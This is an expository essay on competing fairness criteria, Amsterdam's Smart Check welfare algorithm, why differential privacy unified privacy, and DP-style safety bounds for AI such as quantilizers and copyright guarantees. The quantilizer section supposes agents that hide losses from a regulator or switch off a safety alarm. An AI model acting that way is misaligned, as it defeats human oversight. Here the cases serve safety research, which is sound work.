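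A designer could also equalize false positive rates by making the predictions worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel blurred the risk estimates for Black defendants until the rates matched. The blurred estimates ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender only 57% of the time, compared with 76% originally and 50% for guessing.

A policy that harms a group can even improve the group's false positive rate. Suppose a court wrongly detains 100 of the 500 Black defendants who would not reoffend. Police then start arresting Black residents for minor drug offences, and the court releases 500 of them, none of whom reoffend. The false positive rate falls from 20% (100 of 500) to 10% (100 of 1,000).

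These are good reasons not to treat unequal error rates as proof of discrimination, as Hedden's coins also suggested. But a single threshold holds everyone to the same standard only if the risk estimates are equally good for everyone. The COMPAS scores ignore sex, and women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, so a single cutoff would be stricter for women. Corbett-Davies and Goel would let the program take sex into account. Biased arrests are harder to correct for, because nobody has the true outcomes. Corbett-Davies and Goel also accept that a policymaker might want different thresholds for people whom detention harms more, such as single parents.

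### Credit scores after the loan

The criteria describe a group at one moment, but a loan changes the borrower's prospects. Repaying it raises her credit score and defaulting lowers it. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled the effect on a whole group. The change in its average score is

Δ*μ* = Σ *π*(*x*) · *τ*(*x*) · Δ(*x*)

where *π*(*x*) is the share of the group with score *x*, *τ*(*x*) is the chance that the bank lends to someone with that score, and Δ(*x*) is the change in score that such a borrower can expect.

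Suppose repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting subtracts 100. A loan raises a borrower's expected score only if her chance of repaying is above two thirds. The bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it expects a profit only if her chance is above 80%. In a disadvantaged group of 100 people, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 75% chance and 60 have a 40% chance. The bank lends to the safest borrowers first.

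| Lending rule | Loans to the group | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Bank maximizes profit | 20 | +7.0 |
| Bank lends to everyone whose score should rise | 40 | +9.5 |
| Demographic parity with a group in which 70% get loans | 70 | −2.5 |

Parity does harm here because 30 of the loans go to people who will probably default. A moderate increase in lending would have helped. The profit-maximizing bank can't lower the average score, because it demands a higher chance of repayment than a borrower needs to benefit on average. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this under a mild assumption. They also show that equal opportunity, which equalizes approval rates among people who would repay, can raise or lower scores, though in some cases it avoids harm that parity causes. Their experiments with American credit scores from 2003 agreed with the theory.

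The case against parity is weaker if the bank underestimates how often a group repays, because a rule that forces it to lend more then does harm in fewer situations. The model also assumes that a refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged, and it doesn't directly count her other losses from being refused.

Researchers have since included delayed effects in formal fairness guarantees. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a training method that keeps the probability of returning a model with unfair long-term effects below a limit the user sets. The user still has to decide which long-term effects matter and needs enough data to estimate them.

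### Five traps

Fairness criteria also leave out much of the setting in which people use a program. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that computer scientists' habit of isolating a problem from its surroundings can make technical remedies ineffective or even dangerous. They describe five traps, which *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) summarizes. The *framing trap* is modelling only part of the system that is supposed to be fair, such as a risk score without the judge who reads it. The *portability trap* is moving a tool to a setting it was not built for, as courts across the United States did with a risk assessment developed on 452 defendants in Ohio. The *formalism trap* is expecting a formula to capture a concept that also depends on procedure and context and that people still contest. The *ripple effect trap* is overlooking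 how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people around it. The *solutionism trap* is never considering that the best solution might not involve technology.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried hard to avoid such mistakes. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a program to select welfare applications for investigation. Journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published an investigation of the project in June 2025. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts the project, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the journalists' methods and gives the figures.

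Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants at home, and they find no wrongdoing in more than half of the applications they investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer applications and choose them better. It trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past cases, using 15 facts about each applicant, such as total assets and previous benefits. It left out sex, age and nationality, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

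The city defined bias by the *false positive share*, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in the group. It wanted each group to bear the same burden of needless investigations. Lighthouse Reports calculated this and three other measures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
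| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last against Dutch ones. The gap looks smaller by the city's measure than by the false positive rate, because the city's measure divides by everyone in the group, and a smaller share of the non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate.

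The city found that, even by its own measure, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It responded by *reweighting* the training data so that past cases that had warranted investigation counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if the applicant had a Western one. Cases that had not warranted investigation were weighted the opposite way. This almost closed the gap in false positive shares, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the model's existing tendency to wrongly flag full-time parents. The incompatibility theorem rules out closing every gap at once, but a more accurate model might still narrow several, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the result when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

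The city then piloted Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August 2023, while the Dutch government's Algorithm Register gives April to July. The bias reversed, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than before and was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate.

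The model's threshold was probably too low, which would explain the extra flags. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversal is harder to explain, though with so few applications, some of the difference between women and men could be due to chance.

Opponents had objected long before the pilot. In March 2022, the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, called for an end to the experiment. It said the project affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women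 in particular postcodes. He also questioned whether a government may judge people's future behaviour from data about the past, and asked why the city didn't instead build a program to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify given the bias it had revealed. Members of the project team wanted about one more year to improve the model, but the project's manager accepted that the city could not say for certain that it wasn't discriminating. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

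### Language models

Smart Check made one kind of decision about one city's applicants, and investigators could later determine whether its flags were right. A general-purpose language model, by contrast, may edit an email, explain a disease and assess a CV. Anthis, Lum and colleagues argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) that such a model cannot be fair in general under any existing technical definition.

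To compare false positive rates, an auditor needs a population, a decision and a correct answer. The concept of a false positive doesn't apply when a language model edits an email, and the model's training text is not a sample of any identifiable population. Anthis and colleagues cite a proof that, even among ordinary classifiers, no nontrivial model can be fair on every population people might apply it to. Individual fairness would need a similarity metric for each use.

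Withholding sensitive facts doesn't work either. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Alice grew up in Portugal and so had an easy time on a trip to South America. If "Portugal" is removed, the reader can no longer infer that she probably went to Brazil, where people speak Portuguese. A lender may want a model that has no information about an applicant's sex, but a doctor may need one that takes a patient's sex and pregnancy into account. A model that ignored every attribute that is sensitive in some setting would be of little use.

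Some fairness criteria stop being useful when they are applied to a different kind of system. A search engine can be fair to websites by giving similar ones similar exposure. If a language model explains how to roast coffee using what it has learned from those websites, and sends nobody to them, it meets this criterion trivially because every site gets zero exposure.

Researchers test language models for bias, for example by checking whether a model's advice changes when the user mentions being a woman. Anthis and colleagues consider these tests informative but say that passing them doesn't make a model fair. A model might pass by giving men and women the same bad advice.

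"Impossibility" in their title has a weaker sense than it does for risk scores, because Anthis and colleagues state that they did not develop their claims mathematically and that a new framework designed for general-purpose systems might avoid the difficulties. They also recommend evaluating models in particular contexts. When an employer uses a language model to choose which candidates to interview, there is a decision to audit, and the usual fairness criteria apply, with their usual problems. Their argument is a reason to doubt any certificate that a model is fair for every purpose, but the employer still needs to check its own use of the model.

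### What an audit can still do

*Fairness Across Fields* (2026), which compares software engineering with the human sciences, criticizes formal definitions for reducing fairness to a property of a system that someone can verify. Defenders can answer that the criteria are useful because systems can be checked against them, even when the criteria don't settle what is fair. Amsterdam discovered the reversal because it had chosen a measure before the pilot began. Lighthouse Reports could question that choice, and calculate what other measures would have shown, because the city supplied the necessary counts for each group. During an earlier investigation, Rotterdam told the same journalists that it had never tested whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

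Amsterdam also applied its test to its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. When the pilot ended, the city went back to relying on the caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that this too meant choosing a biased process. Only the test provided figures to support his complaint.

An audit covers only the groups that somebody thinks to include. The city did not check whether Smart Check treated parents differently, and the journalists found that gap. A favourable result can also reassure people more than it should. Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022) warn in *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* that mathematical definitions can give the impression that a system respects a value when it doesn't. They cite research in which members of the public had trouble understanding the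 criteria, and those who understood demographic parity better tended to like it less.

The Participation Council objected mainly to the city experimenting on welfare applicants with an algorithm, and equal false positive shares would not have removed that objection.

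## Why privacy got one core definition and fairness got several

Aaron Roth, who has worked on both privacy and fairness, calls differential privacy "kind of the right definition" of privacy because it gives people strong guarantees and still lets analysts do powerful things with data. He expects fairness always to have several definitions that may compete, even after further research. Even under a single definition, he says, more fairness by race might mean less by gender. He and Michael Kearns discussed this contrast in a getAbstract interview before the 2020 census, *When You Talk to People About Fairness, the Conversation Immediately Becomes Political*.

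### Comparing Alice with her own absence

Differential privacy compares two situations that differ only in whether Alice's record is in the data, so nobody has to decide who resembles her or what she deserves. Fairness compares her with Bob, which requires a judgment about which differences between them should count. Individual fairness leaves this judgment to a similarity metric, and *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (2022) calls the need for a new metric in each problem an obvious drawback.

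*An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) keeps the inequality from differential privacy and changes only the comparison. Under its *differential fairness*, the probability of an outcome may differ by a factor of at most e^ε between any two combinations of protected attributes. A lender that approves 60% of white women and Black men but 40% of white men and Black women has equal approval rates by sex and by race. But the rates for some combinations differ by a factor of 1.5, so the smallest ε the lender satisfies is about 0.41.

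That improves on checking sex and race separately. But at ε = 0 the condition is demographic parity across every combination of attributes, so even a lender that made no mistakes could violate it. Borrowing the inequality from privacy therefore added another fairness criterion without resolving the disagreement about the others.

Privacy researchers also have to choose a comparison, which determines whether they protect a single sentence or everything a person wrote. But they can usually rank the options, since a guarantee for everything Alice wrote also covers each of her sentences. Fairness by race and fairness by sex can't be ranked this way, because equal treatment by one does not imply equal treatment by the other.

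### Scarce jobs and shared noise

The noise that hides Alice's record in a count also hides Bob's, but only one of them can get a job they both want. Roth thinks people would say "why not?" if asked whether they would like more privacy while keeping all the services they use. But when asked about fairness, they immediately want to know who the definition protects, how much, and whether it is meant to correct a present disadvantage or a past injustice.

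In his question about privacy, Roth assumes that the services stay as good as before, but protecting privacy often makes data less accurate, and more so for some groups than for others. Datta and colleagues cite an analysis in which the census method reduced the reported population of Native American reservations with fewer than 5,000 people by 34% on average, which could affect whether a community gets money for a road or a school. Noise centred on zero should raise as many counts as it lowers, so a loss that large probably came from the adjustments made afterwards. *How unfair is private learning?* (2022) proves that, in the settings it studies, private algorithms that are accurate overall must be less accurate for some groups than for others. In the interview, Roth called the coming census a good test case for privacy regulation, and it led to a political fight and a ban.

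Scarcity also doesn't explain why fairness criteria conflict. The theorem of Kleinberg and his co-authors doesn't assume a limited number of places. Even if a court could release every defendant, its risk scores still couldn't meet all three conditions. Competition for jobs or loans only makes people care more about which criterion is chosen.

### A property of the procedure

An engineer can prove that a mechanism satisfies differential privacy without seeing any data, but checking whether a classifier has equal false positive rates across groups requires knowing whom it will classify. A classifier that passes in one city may fail in another with different base rates. In their survey of privacy definitions, *SoK: Differential Privacies*, Desfontaines and Pejó (2020) explain that earlier definitions such as k-anonymity described the published dataset, and that differential privacy changed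 this by describing the process that produces the output.

Composition relies on the guarantee holding whatever the attacker knows. Some variants of differential privacy allow less noise by assuming that the attacker knows little about the data, and Desfontaines and Pejó show that these generally do not compose. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients and an attacker has no idea which of them have HIV. He learns almost nothing about patient 4217 from the exact number who do, because he is uncertain about all the others. The exact number excluding her is just as harmless on its own. If the hospital publishes both, he can subtract one from the other and learn her status. Differential privacy adds fresh random noise to each answer instead of relying on the attacker's ignorance, so a second answer weakens the protection by a known amount.

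This probably helped differential privacy become the core definition of privacy, but it can't be the whole explanation. Individual fairness is also a condition on the procedure and doesn't depend on base rates, yet people still disagree about it because they disagree about the metric.

### A way to satisfy everyone

If one regulator demands ε = 1 and another demands ε = 0.1, a publisher can satisfy both by adding enough noise for the stricter one. A publisher who releases nothing satisfies any limit on ε. But more noise makes a release less useful, and the need for a useful release was also the obstacle to Dalenius's goal.

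Making a program cruder doesn't reconcile the fairness criteria. Suppose that 50% of one group and 30% of another will reoffend, and a program gives everyone a score of 40%. The average score is 40% for reoffenders in both groups and for everyone else, so the scores satisfy both balance conditions. But they are not calibrated, because half of the people who score 40% in the first group reoffend. If the program instead gives everyone in the first group a score of 50% and everyone in the second 30%, the scores are calibrated but violate balance, because the average score of reoffenders now differs between the groups. A more accurate program would satisfy all three conditions only if its predictions were perfect.

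Allowing tolerances in the fairness definitions weakens this contrast, because each definition then limits the gap between groups instead of requiring equality. But the definitions conflict again as the tolerances shrink to zero, whereas a publisher can still satisfy differential privacy as ε shrinks to zero by publishing nothing.

Requiring exact equality also causes problems for private algorithms. Datta and colleagues cite a proof that a classifier can satisfy both differential privacy and popular fairness criteria only if it is trivial. A private training procedure that might return a particular classifier on one dataset must have at least a tiny chance of returning it on every other dataset, including those where that classifier is unfair. This is a problem only if exact equality is required every time.

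This is the only explanation so far that accounts for the impossibility theorem. It also predicts that fairness requirements are compatible whenever some procedure satisfies them all.

### What ε can absorb

People disagree about privacy too, but they can express much of their disagreement as different values of one parameter, ε. Someone who wants ε = 0.1 and someone who would accept ε = 10 can use the same theorems and software. Desfontaines and Pejó list proposals for choosing ε based on economic incentives, people's preferences or how well an attacker could guess. None of these has settled the disagreement, and *ATTAXONOMY* (2024) points out that practitioners still need to better understand how ε affects the success of different attacks.

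A lender's fairness constraint also includes a number, *γ*, which is the largest gap the lender will tolerate. Lowering *γ* might satisfy someone who thinks a five-point gap in wrongful refusals is too large, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks the lender should equalize predictive value instead.

Even in privacy, ε alone does not fully describe the protection a system provides. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) discusses a public register of systems that use differential privacy. The register's proposed entries include the variant of the definition, the unit it protects, the privacy-loss parameters and any quantities published without protection, such as the state totals in the census.

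### Two hundred variants

Desfontaines and Pejó counted about 200 definitions inspired by differential privacy in the 2020 version of their survey and about 225 in the 2022 revision. More have followed, and Meisingseth and Rechberger (2025) review many proposals just for combining differential privacy with cryptography. Datta and colleagues put the number of technical definitions of fairness at over 21, so by count alone, privacy is the more divided subject.

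The count is generous, because it includes every definition that a paper presents as new, and researchers have sometimes invented the same one several times under different names. Desfontaines and Pejó sort the variants by which of seven aspects of the original they change:

| Aspect | Original definition | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the privacy loss | Worst case over all outputs | Average the loss, or allow rare exceptions (δ) |
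| What to protect | One person's record | One attribute, or several people's records |
| Variation between people | Same ε for everyone | A separate ε for each user |
| What the attacker knows | Everything except one record | Only part of the data |
| Describing what he learns | Ratio of probabilities | His error rates when he guesses between two datasets |
| Baseline for what he learns | No other leak | Allow for information that leaks in another way |
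| Computing power | Unlimited | Limited |

Researchers can combine changes to different aspects. With only three options for each, there would be 3⁷ = 2,187 possible definitions.

Many of these definitions are closely related. Desfontaines and Pejó call one definition stronger than another if any guarantee under the first implies some guarantee under the second, and the first can also deliver whatever level of the second is required. The original definition is stronger in this sense than *zero-concentrated differential privacy*, which measures privacy loss by a number ρ (rho). A mechanism with ε = 0.1 has a ρ of at most ε²/2, or 0.005. Values of ρ add up, so 100 uses have a total of at most 0.5, which converts back to an ε of about 5.8 with δ equal to one in a million. For the same 100 uses, the advanced composition formula gives 6.3 and simple addition gives 10. The variant gives a tighter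 bound on total privacy loss, and using it doesn't require a different view of what privacy is. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) likewise describes most variants as relaxing or reinterpreting the original rather than introducing a fundamentally new notion.

Other variants do reflect different opinions about what deserves protection. *One-sided differential privacy* protects only the records a policy marks as sensitive, on the grounds that revealing that somebody has cancer is worse than revealing that they don't. *Individual differential privacy* requires the guarantee only between the dataset the publisher holds and its neighbours. At the other extreme, *free lunch privacy* requires that an attacker be unable to distinguish between any two datasets, which leaves almost nothing worth publishing. A patient and a hospital could reasonably disagree about which of these to adopt.

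Different definitions of privacy would not face an impossibility theorem, because a publisher who releases nothing satisfies all of them. Privacy has one core definition in the sense that most variants of differential privacy start from the same inequality and many can be converted into one another, but researchers still disagree about what to protect.

### Calibration for every identifiable group

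If the trouble with fairness is that no procedure satisfies all its criteria, a set of criteria that one procedure can satisfy should behave more like privacy. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed such a set. It started from a weakness of calibration: a lender can satisfy it by giving everyone in a group the group's average score. Suppose a disadvantaged group has 100 members, of whom 50 have an 80% chance of repaying a loan and 50 have a 20% chance. A score of 50% for all of them is perfectly calibrated, but it badly hurts the loan prospects of the 50 who are likely to repay.

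*Multicalibration* requires scores to be calibrated, to within a tolerance *α*, on every group in a large collection. The collection might include every group defined by some combination of four attributes, and the groups may overlap. If borrowers with steady jobs are more reliable and the collection includes them as a group, their scores must reflect their higher repayment rate.

A computer learns such scores by correcting mistakes one at a time. It looks for a group whose members have the same score but whose repayment rate differs from that score, moves their score towards the observed rate, and looks again. In the example, it finds that 40 of the 50 people with steady jobs repaid and raises their score to 80%. It then finds that 10 of the other 50 repaid and lowers their score to 20%. Each correction brings the scores closer to the true probabilities, so the process must end.

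Because the computer keeps choosing new groups after looking at the data, it could correct for coincidences. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues guard against this by making the learning procedure differentially private, so that no single example has much influence. The number of examples they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so by their bound, protecting a million groups takes about twice as many examples as protecting a thousand. The running time, however, grows in proportion to the number of groups, and they prove that a general shortcut would also solve a notoriously hard learning problem.

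Multicalibration requires little loss of accuracy. Any predictor has a multicalibrated replacement whose average squared error is less than 6*α* higher. At *α* = 0.01, this bound still allows an increase of up to 0.06, which is not trivial, but Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove that large corrections make the predictions more accurate.

Multicalibration does not require equal error rates across groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend this with the example of a forecast, made a year in advance, for ten winter days in two cities. It gives an 80% chance of rain each day in city A and 20% in city B, and it then rains on eight days in A and two in B. The mayor of A complains that the forecast gave her city's sunny days a much higher chance of rain than B's, though they were just as sunny. Her complaint is weak because nobody could have told A's sunny days from its rainy ones in advance.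 A defendant who would have stayed out of trouble is in the same statistical position as one of A's sunny days, but she may be jailed because of the prediction.

The method also can't protect groups that are very small or that the available data doesn't identify, and it does nothing about unfair data, such as biased arrest records.

### Predictions that pass every test

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, went further in the direction of differential privacy. They imagine a medical board auditing a program that predicts each patient's chance of surviving for five years. The board receives patients' files, either with the real outcomes or with outcomes simulated from the program's predictions, so that a patient with a predicted chance of 70% survives in 70% of simulations. The program passes if, for every test *A* in an agreed collection,

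|Pr[*A* accepts a real file] − Pr[*A* accepts a simulated file]| ≤ ε

Like differential privacy, the definition limits how well anyone can distinguish two situations. But its ε limits the difference between probabilities instead of their ratio, and its guarantee depends on the population as well as the program.

The board may see only the files, see the program's predictions as well, run the program on other patients, or even read its code. When it sees the files and the predictions, the requirement is essentially equivalent to multicalibration, and a program can pass without being much more complicated than the tests. If the board can also run the program, it can use much stronger tests, and under plausible assumptions no efficient program can pass them in some situations. Dwork and colleagues take this as support for giving auditors at least the right to query a program, rather than just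 a record of its past predictions.

A program can pass every test and still be wrong about individuals. Suppose half of the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no feasible computation can tell which are which. A program that predicts a 50% chance of survival for everyone would then pass, and a patient who was sure to survive could lose a treatment because of that prediction. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their method can produce a model whose errors no efficient inspection will detect.

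Auditors can add more groups or tests without creating a contradiction, because the true probabilities satisfy all of them, just as publishing nothing satisfies every privacy requirement. The true probabilities do not generally produce equal error rates, which is why that criterion conflicts with the rest. Someone who thought calibration was the essence of fairness could therefore claim that fairness also has one core definition, with stricter and looser versions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, however, find it "hard to imagine a universal definition of fairness", since different situations call for different protections.

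### Keeping the part that could be proved

Privacy may look more unified than fairness only because privacy researchers were more willing to narrow their subject. They gave up Dalenius's goal when it proved impossible, and they treated inferences about groups as a separate problem. Datta and colleagues call differential privacy a "very specific notion" that the AI community has adopted as a gold standard. They cite a survey in which 64% of American adults were uncomfortable with organizations sharing their personal data with outside researchers, even to improve society. Adding noise to the researchers' published results would not address that objection.

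The catalogue of variants is orderly partly because of the same habit. Desfontaines and Pejó left out definitions that describe the published data, such as k-anonymity, and definitions that offer no clear guarantee against a specified attacker. Including them would make the relations between privacy definitions look much less tidy.

The objection explains well why differential privacy can seem more complete than it is. But the protections that differential privacy leaves out are mostly compatible with it. A company can publish statistics with ε = 0.1 and also collect less data, ask for consent and obey rules about how lenders may use what they learn. None of these measures makes the differential privacy inequality harder to satisfy. A court that adopts calibration as its definition of fairness can't address the remaining complaints by adding rules in this way, because if base rates differ,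 also requiring equal error rates would break the calibration.

Accuracy is the main exception. A reservation that needs a correct population count to qualify for a school can get that count only if its residents have less privacy.

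## Guarantees for AI systems modelled on differential privacy

The inequality that defines differential privacy contains nothing specific to privacy, and researchers have used the same form to limit other harms. They choose a *reference distribution*, meaning the output probabilities of some system whose behaviour people accept. They then require that, for every set *S* of outputs,

Pr[the new system's output is in *S*] ≤ *c* · Pr[the reference's output is in *S*]

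where *c* is a fixed factor. Suppose *c* is 100 and the reference does a certain kind of harm once in a billion uses. The new system then does it at most once in ten million. Nobody has to list the harms in advance, because *S* can be any set of outputs, including ones whose danger nobody has noticed. But the bound rules out nothing that the reference does one time in 100 or more.

Differential privacy limits how far a probability can fall as well as how far it can rise. A guarantee against harm needs only the upper limit, because it is fine for the new system to do harm less often than the reference.

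### Quantilizers

An agent that maximizes a score takes whichever action scores highest, even if its designers would have forbidden that action had they thought of it. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a milder kind of agent called a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her idea with the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market, whether or not this causes a crash.

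A quantilizer starts from a reference, such as the strategies human traders might choose, each with its probability. It ranks these strategies by expected score and picks one at random from the best fraction *q*, keeping their relative probabilities. Suppose *q* is 0.01 and a human trader has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing a strategy that crashes the market. The best 1% of strategies have a total probability of 0.01 under the reference, so the quantilizer divides each of their probabilities by 0.01 to make them add up to 1. The probability of choosing a crash strategy rises to 0.000001/0.01, or one in 10,000, if all the crash strategies are in the best 1%, and falls to zero if none are. A maximizer would crash the market every time if a crash strategy had the highest score.

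In general, a quantilizer makes any event at most 1/*q* times as likely as the reference does, so *c* = 1/*q*. The expected cost of its actions is likewise at most 1/*q* times the reference's. Taylor showed that quantilizing is the best strategy among those with this limit on cost. A smaller *q* allows a higher score but weakens the guarantee.

The factor of 1/*q* also limits how often a quantilizer takes beneficial actions that humans would rarely take. If curing a disease requires an experiment that human researchers would try with a probability of one in a billion, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 will try it with a probability of at most one in ten million.

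Common human mistakes are a more serious problem. Suppose 2% of human traders' strategies involve hiding losses from a regulator, and the score ignores this. If hiding losses is profitable, those strategies could make up the entire top-scoring 1%, and the quantilizer would hide losses every time. The bound permits this, since 100 times 2% is more than 100%. *When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore assumes that designers may leave some failures out of the score but will account for the mistakes they often make themselves. This seems optimistic, because people often make a mistake because they haven't noticed it.

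All of this concerns a single action, and MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

### Learning the reference from examples

Nobody knows the exact probabilities with which a trusted person would act, so engineers have to train a model to imitate her. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers agents that seek a reward while staying close to such an imitation. Developers often fine-tune language models in a similar way. A limit on the usual measure of closeness, *KL divergence*, restricts the average logarithm of the probability ratio rather than every ratio.

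The paper objects that staying close to the imitation may not keep the agent close to the person. An imitator trained on only some of her behaviour can't reliably predict what she would refuse to do in an unfamiliar situation. Suppose a trusted engineer would switch off a safety alarm one time in a billion. The imitator has no data on her in this situation and gives that action a probability of 1%. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 that used the engineer's real probabilities would switch off the alarm at most once in ten million times. If it used the imitator's probabilities, it could switch off the alarm every time.

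The proposed remedy is a *pessimistic* imitator. It assigns each action the lowest probability given by any model of the engineer that is still plausible in light of her past behaviour. The paper sums up the rule as "Don't do anything I might never do". With suitable settings, staying close to this imitator restricts the agent at least as much as staying close to the engineer herself would.

These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, so the agent must sometimes ask for help instead of acting. The paper concedes that this continuing need for human oversight may be a significant drawback. The agent would presumably ask most often in unfamiliar situations, where people may also be least sure what to do.

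### A model that never saw the work

Copyright is another contested value that researchers have tried to define in this way. To prove infringement in the United States, an owner must show that the defendant had access to the protected work and produced something substantially similar. Two poets who write the same poem independently have not copied each other. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, therefore took as their reference a model trained without access to the work. A model is *k-near access-free* if, for every prompt, every output *y* and every protected work *C*,

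Pr[the model outputs *y*] ≤ 2^*k* · Pr[a model trained without *C* outputs *y*]

A model trained without a particular novel is extremely unlikely to reproduce a page of it, so even a large multiple of that probability is negligible.

Training a separate reference for every work would be far too expensive. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data into two halves, so that each protected work appears in only one of them, and train a model on each half. For every possible output they take the lower of the two models' probabilities, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose each model has memorized one poem and recites it half the time, and that otherwise the two behave identically:

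| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Lower of the two | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem A, in the first half of the data | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Poem B, in the second half of the data | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everything else | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The combined model never outputs either poem. Rescaling doubles the other probabilities, so the factor is 2 and *k* is 1. If a work might appear in up to *m* training items, *m* + 1 parts are enough, because at least one part won't contain it.

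Unlike private training, this method needs no added noise. It protects only outputs, so the models' weights could still contain both poems in full. Vyas and colleagues think this is appropriate for copyright, and that leaking a few bits is tolerable too. A few bits can reveal a diagnosis, but a few bits of a poem are too little to count as a copy.

They tested a related method on small images, after adding enough copies of two pictures to make up about 2% of the training data. An ordinary model reproduced both pictures. The protected version rejected any output that was more than 2^500 times as likely under the ordinary model as under either of two reference models. This removed 3.5% of outputs, and none of 2,000 images from the protected model was a copy.

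A factor of 2^500 would be worthless as a privacy guarantee, since it corresponds to an ε of about 347, but it may still be meaningful for copyright. Vyas and colleagues estimate that a model without access to a particular image would produce it with a probability of about 2^−7680. Multiplying that by 2^500 would still leave the chance of an exact copy below 2^−7000. But a slightly altered picture can also infringe copyright, and the estimate doesn't cover the enormous number of possible alterations.

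### How a near access-free model can copy

Aloni Cohen showed in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) that the combined model can copy a work word for word. His example, based on an observation by Thomas Steinke, uses a training procedure that stores each work under a summary of its ideas. Copyright does not protect ideas, so a user may innocently enter the summary as a prompt.

Suppose the work is in the first half of the data. Given the summary, model 1 returns the work with certainty. Model 2 wasn't trained on the work and gives it a probability of, say, 10^−300. The lower of the two probabilities is 10^−300 for the work and zero for everything else, so rescaling raises the work's probability to 100%. This is consistent with the theorem of Vyas and colleagues, which lets the factor vary with the prompt. For this prompt, the factor is 10^300.

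Capping the factor for all prompts isn't enough either, because a user can ask many times. If a model answers with a single bit, the reference is a fair coin, and *k* is 0.1, the cap allows the model to give the correct bit of a novel's text about 53.6% of the time. After 10,000 answers about the same bit, the majority will almost certainly be correct, and the user can move on to the next one. Cohen proved that a user can recover an entire dataset from some near access-free models, however small *k* is.

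Cohen calls a training procedure *tainted* if one fixed user, knowing only a work's ideas, can almost always extract something from the training data, whatever that data is. Such a user can't be to blame, since nobody knows the contents of every possible dataset. Cohen concludes that an adequate definition of copyright protection must rule out tainted procedures, and near access-freeness doesn't. His examples are deliberately perverse, and he accepts that the definition may offer useful protection in many natural settings.

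*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) argues that definitions of this kind are both too strict and too lenient. They are too strict because copyright law lets people reuse ideas and facts, and sometimes even protected expression, as in a parody. Limiting a work's influence on a model can discourage these lawful uses. They are too lenient because copies of a work can appear in many places. If a song's lyrics are on 100 fan pages, a reference model trained without one of those pages will still have learned the lyrics from the other 99, so a model that reproduces them can still meet the definition.

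Cohen agrees with these criticisms but thinks only leniency is fatal, because he wants a condition that is sufficient to prevent infringement. Such a condition is useful to a company that wants to reassure its users, but a court that treated every violation of it as infringement would restrict lawful uses.

### Cohen's clean room

Cohen's replacement takes its name from an engineering practice. To build a compatible version of a rival's product, a company gives its engineers a description of what the product does but never lets them see it, so any resemblance is independent creation.

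His definition compares two versions of a user's whole project, including all her prompts and edits. In the real version she uses the actual model, and in the clean-room version she uses one trained without a particular protected work or anything derived from it. She is *β-blameless* if, in the clean-room version, the chance that her finished product resembles that work, or any other protected work missing from the training data, is at most β (beta). This must hold whichever work the clean room excludes. A training procedure is *(κ, β)-clean* if every β-blameless user has a chance of at most κ (kappa) of copying any protected work when she uses the real model. Under mild assumptions, this definition excludes tainted procedures.

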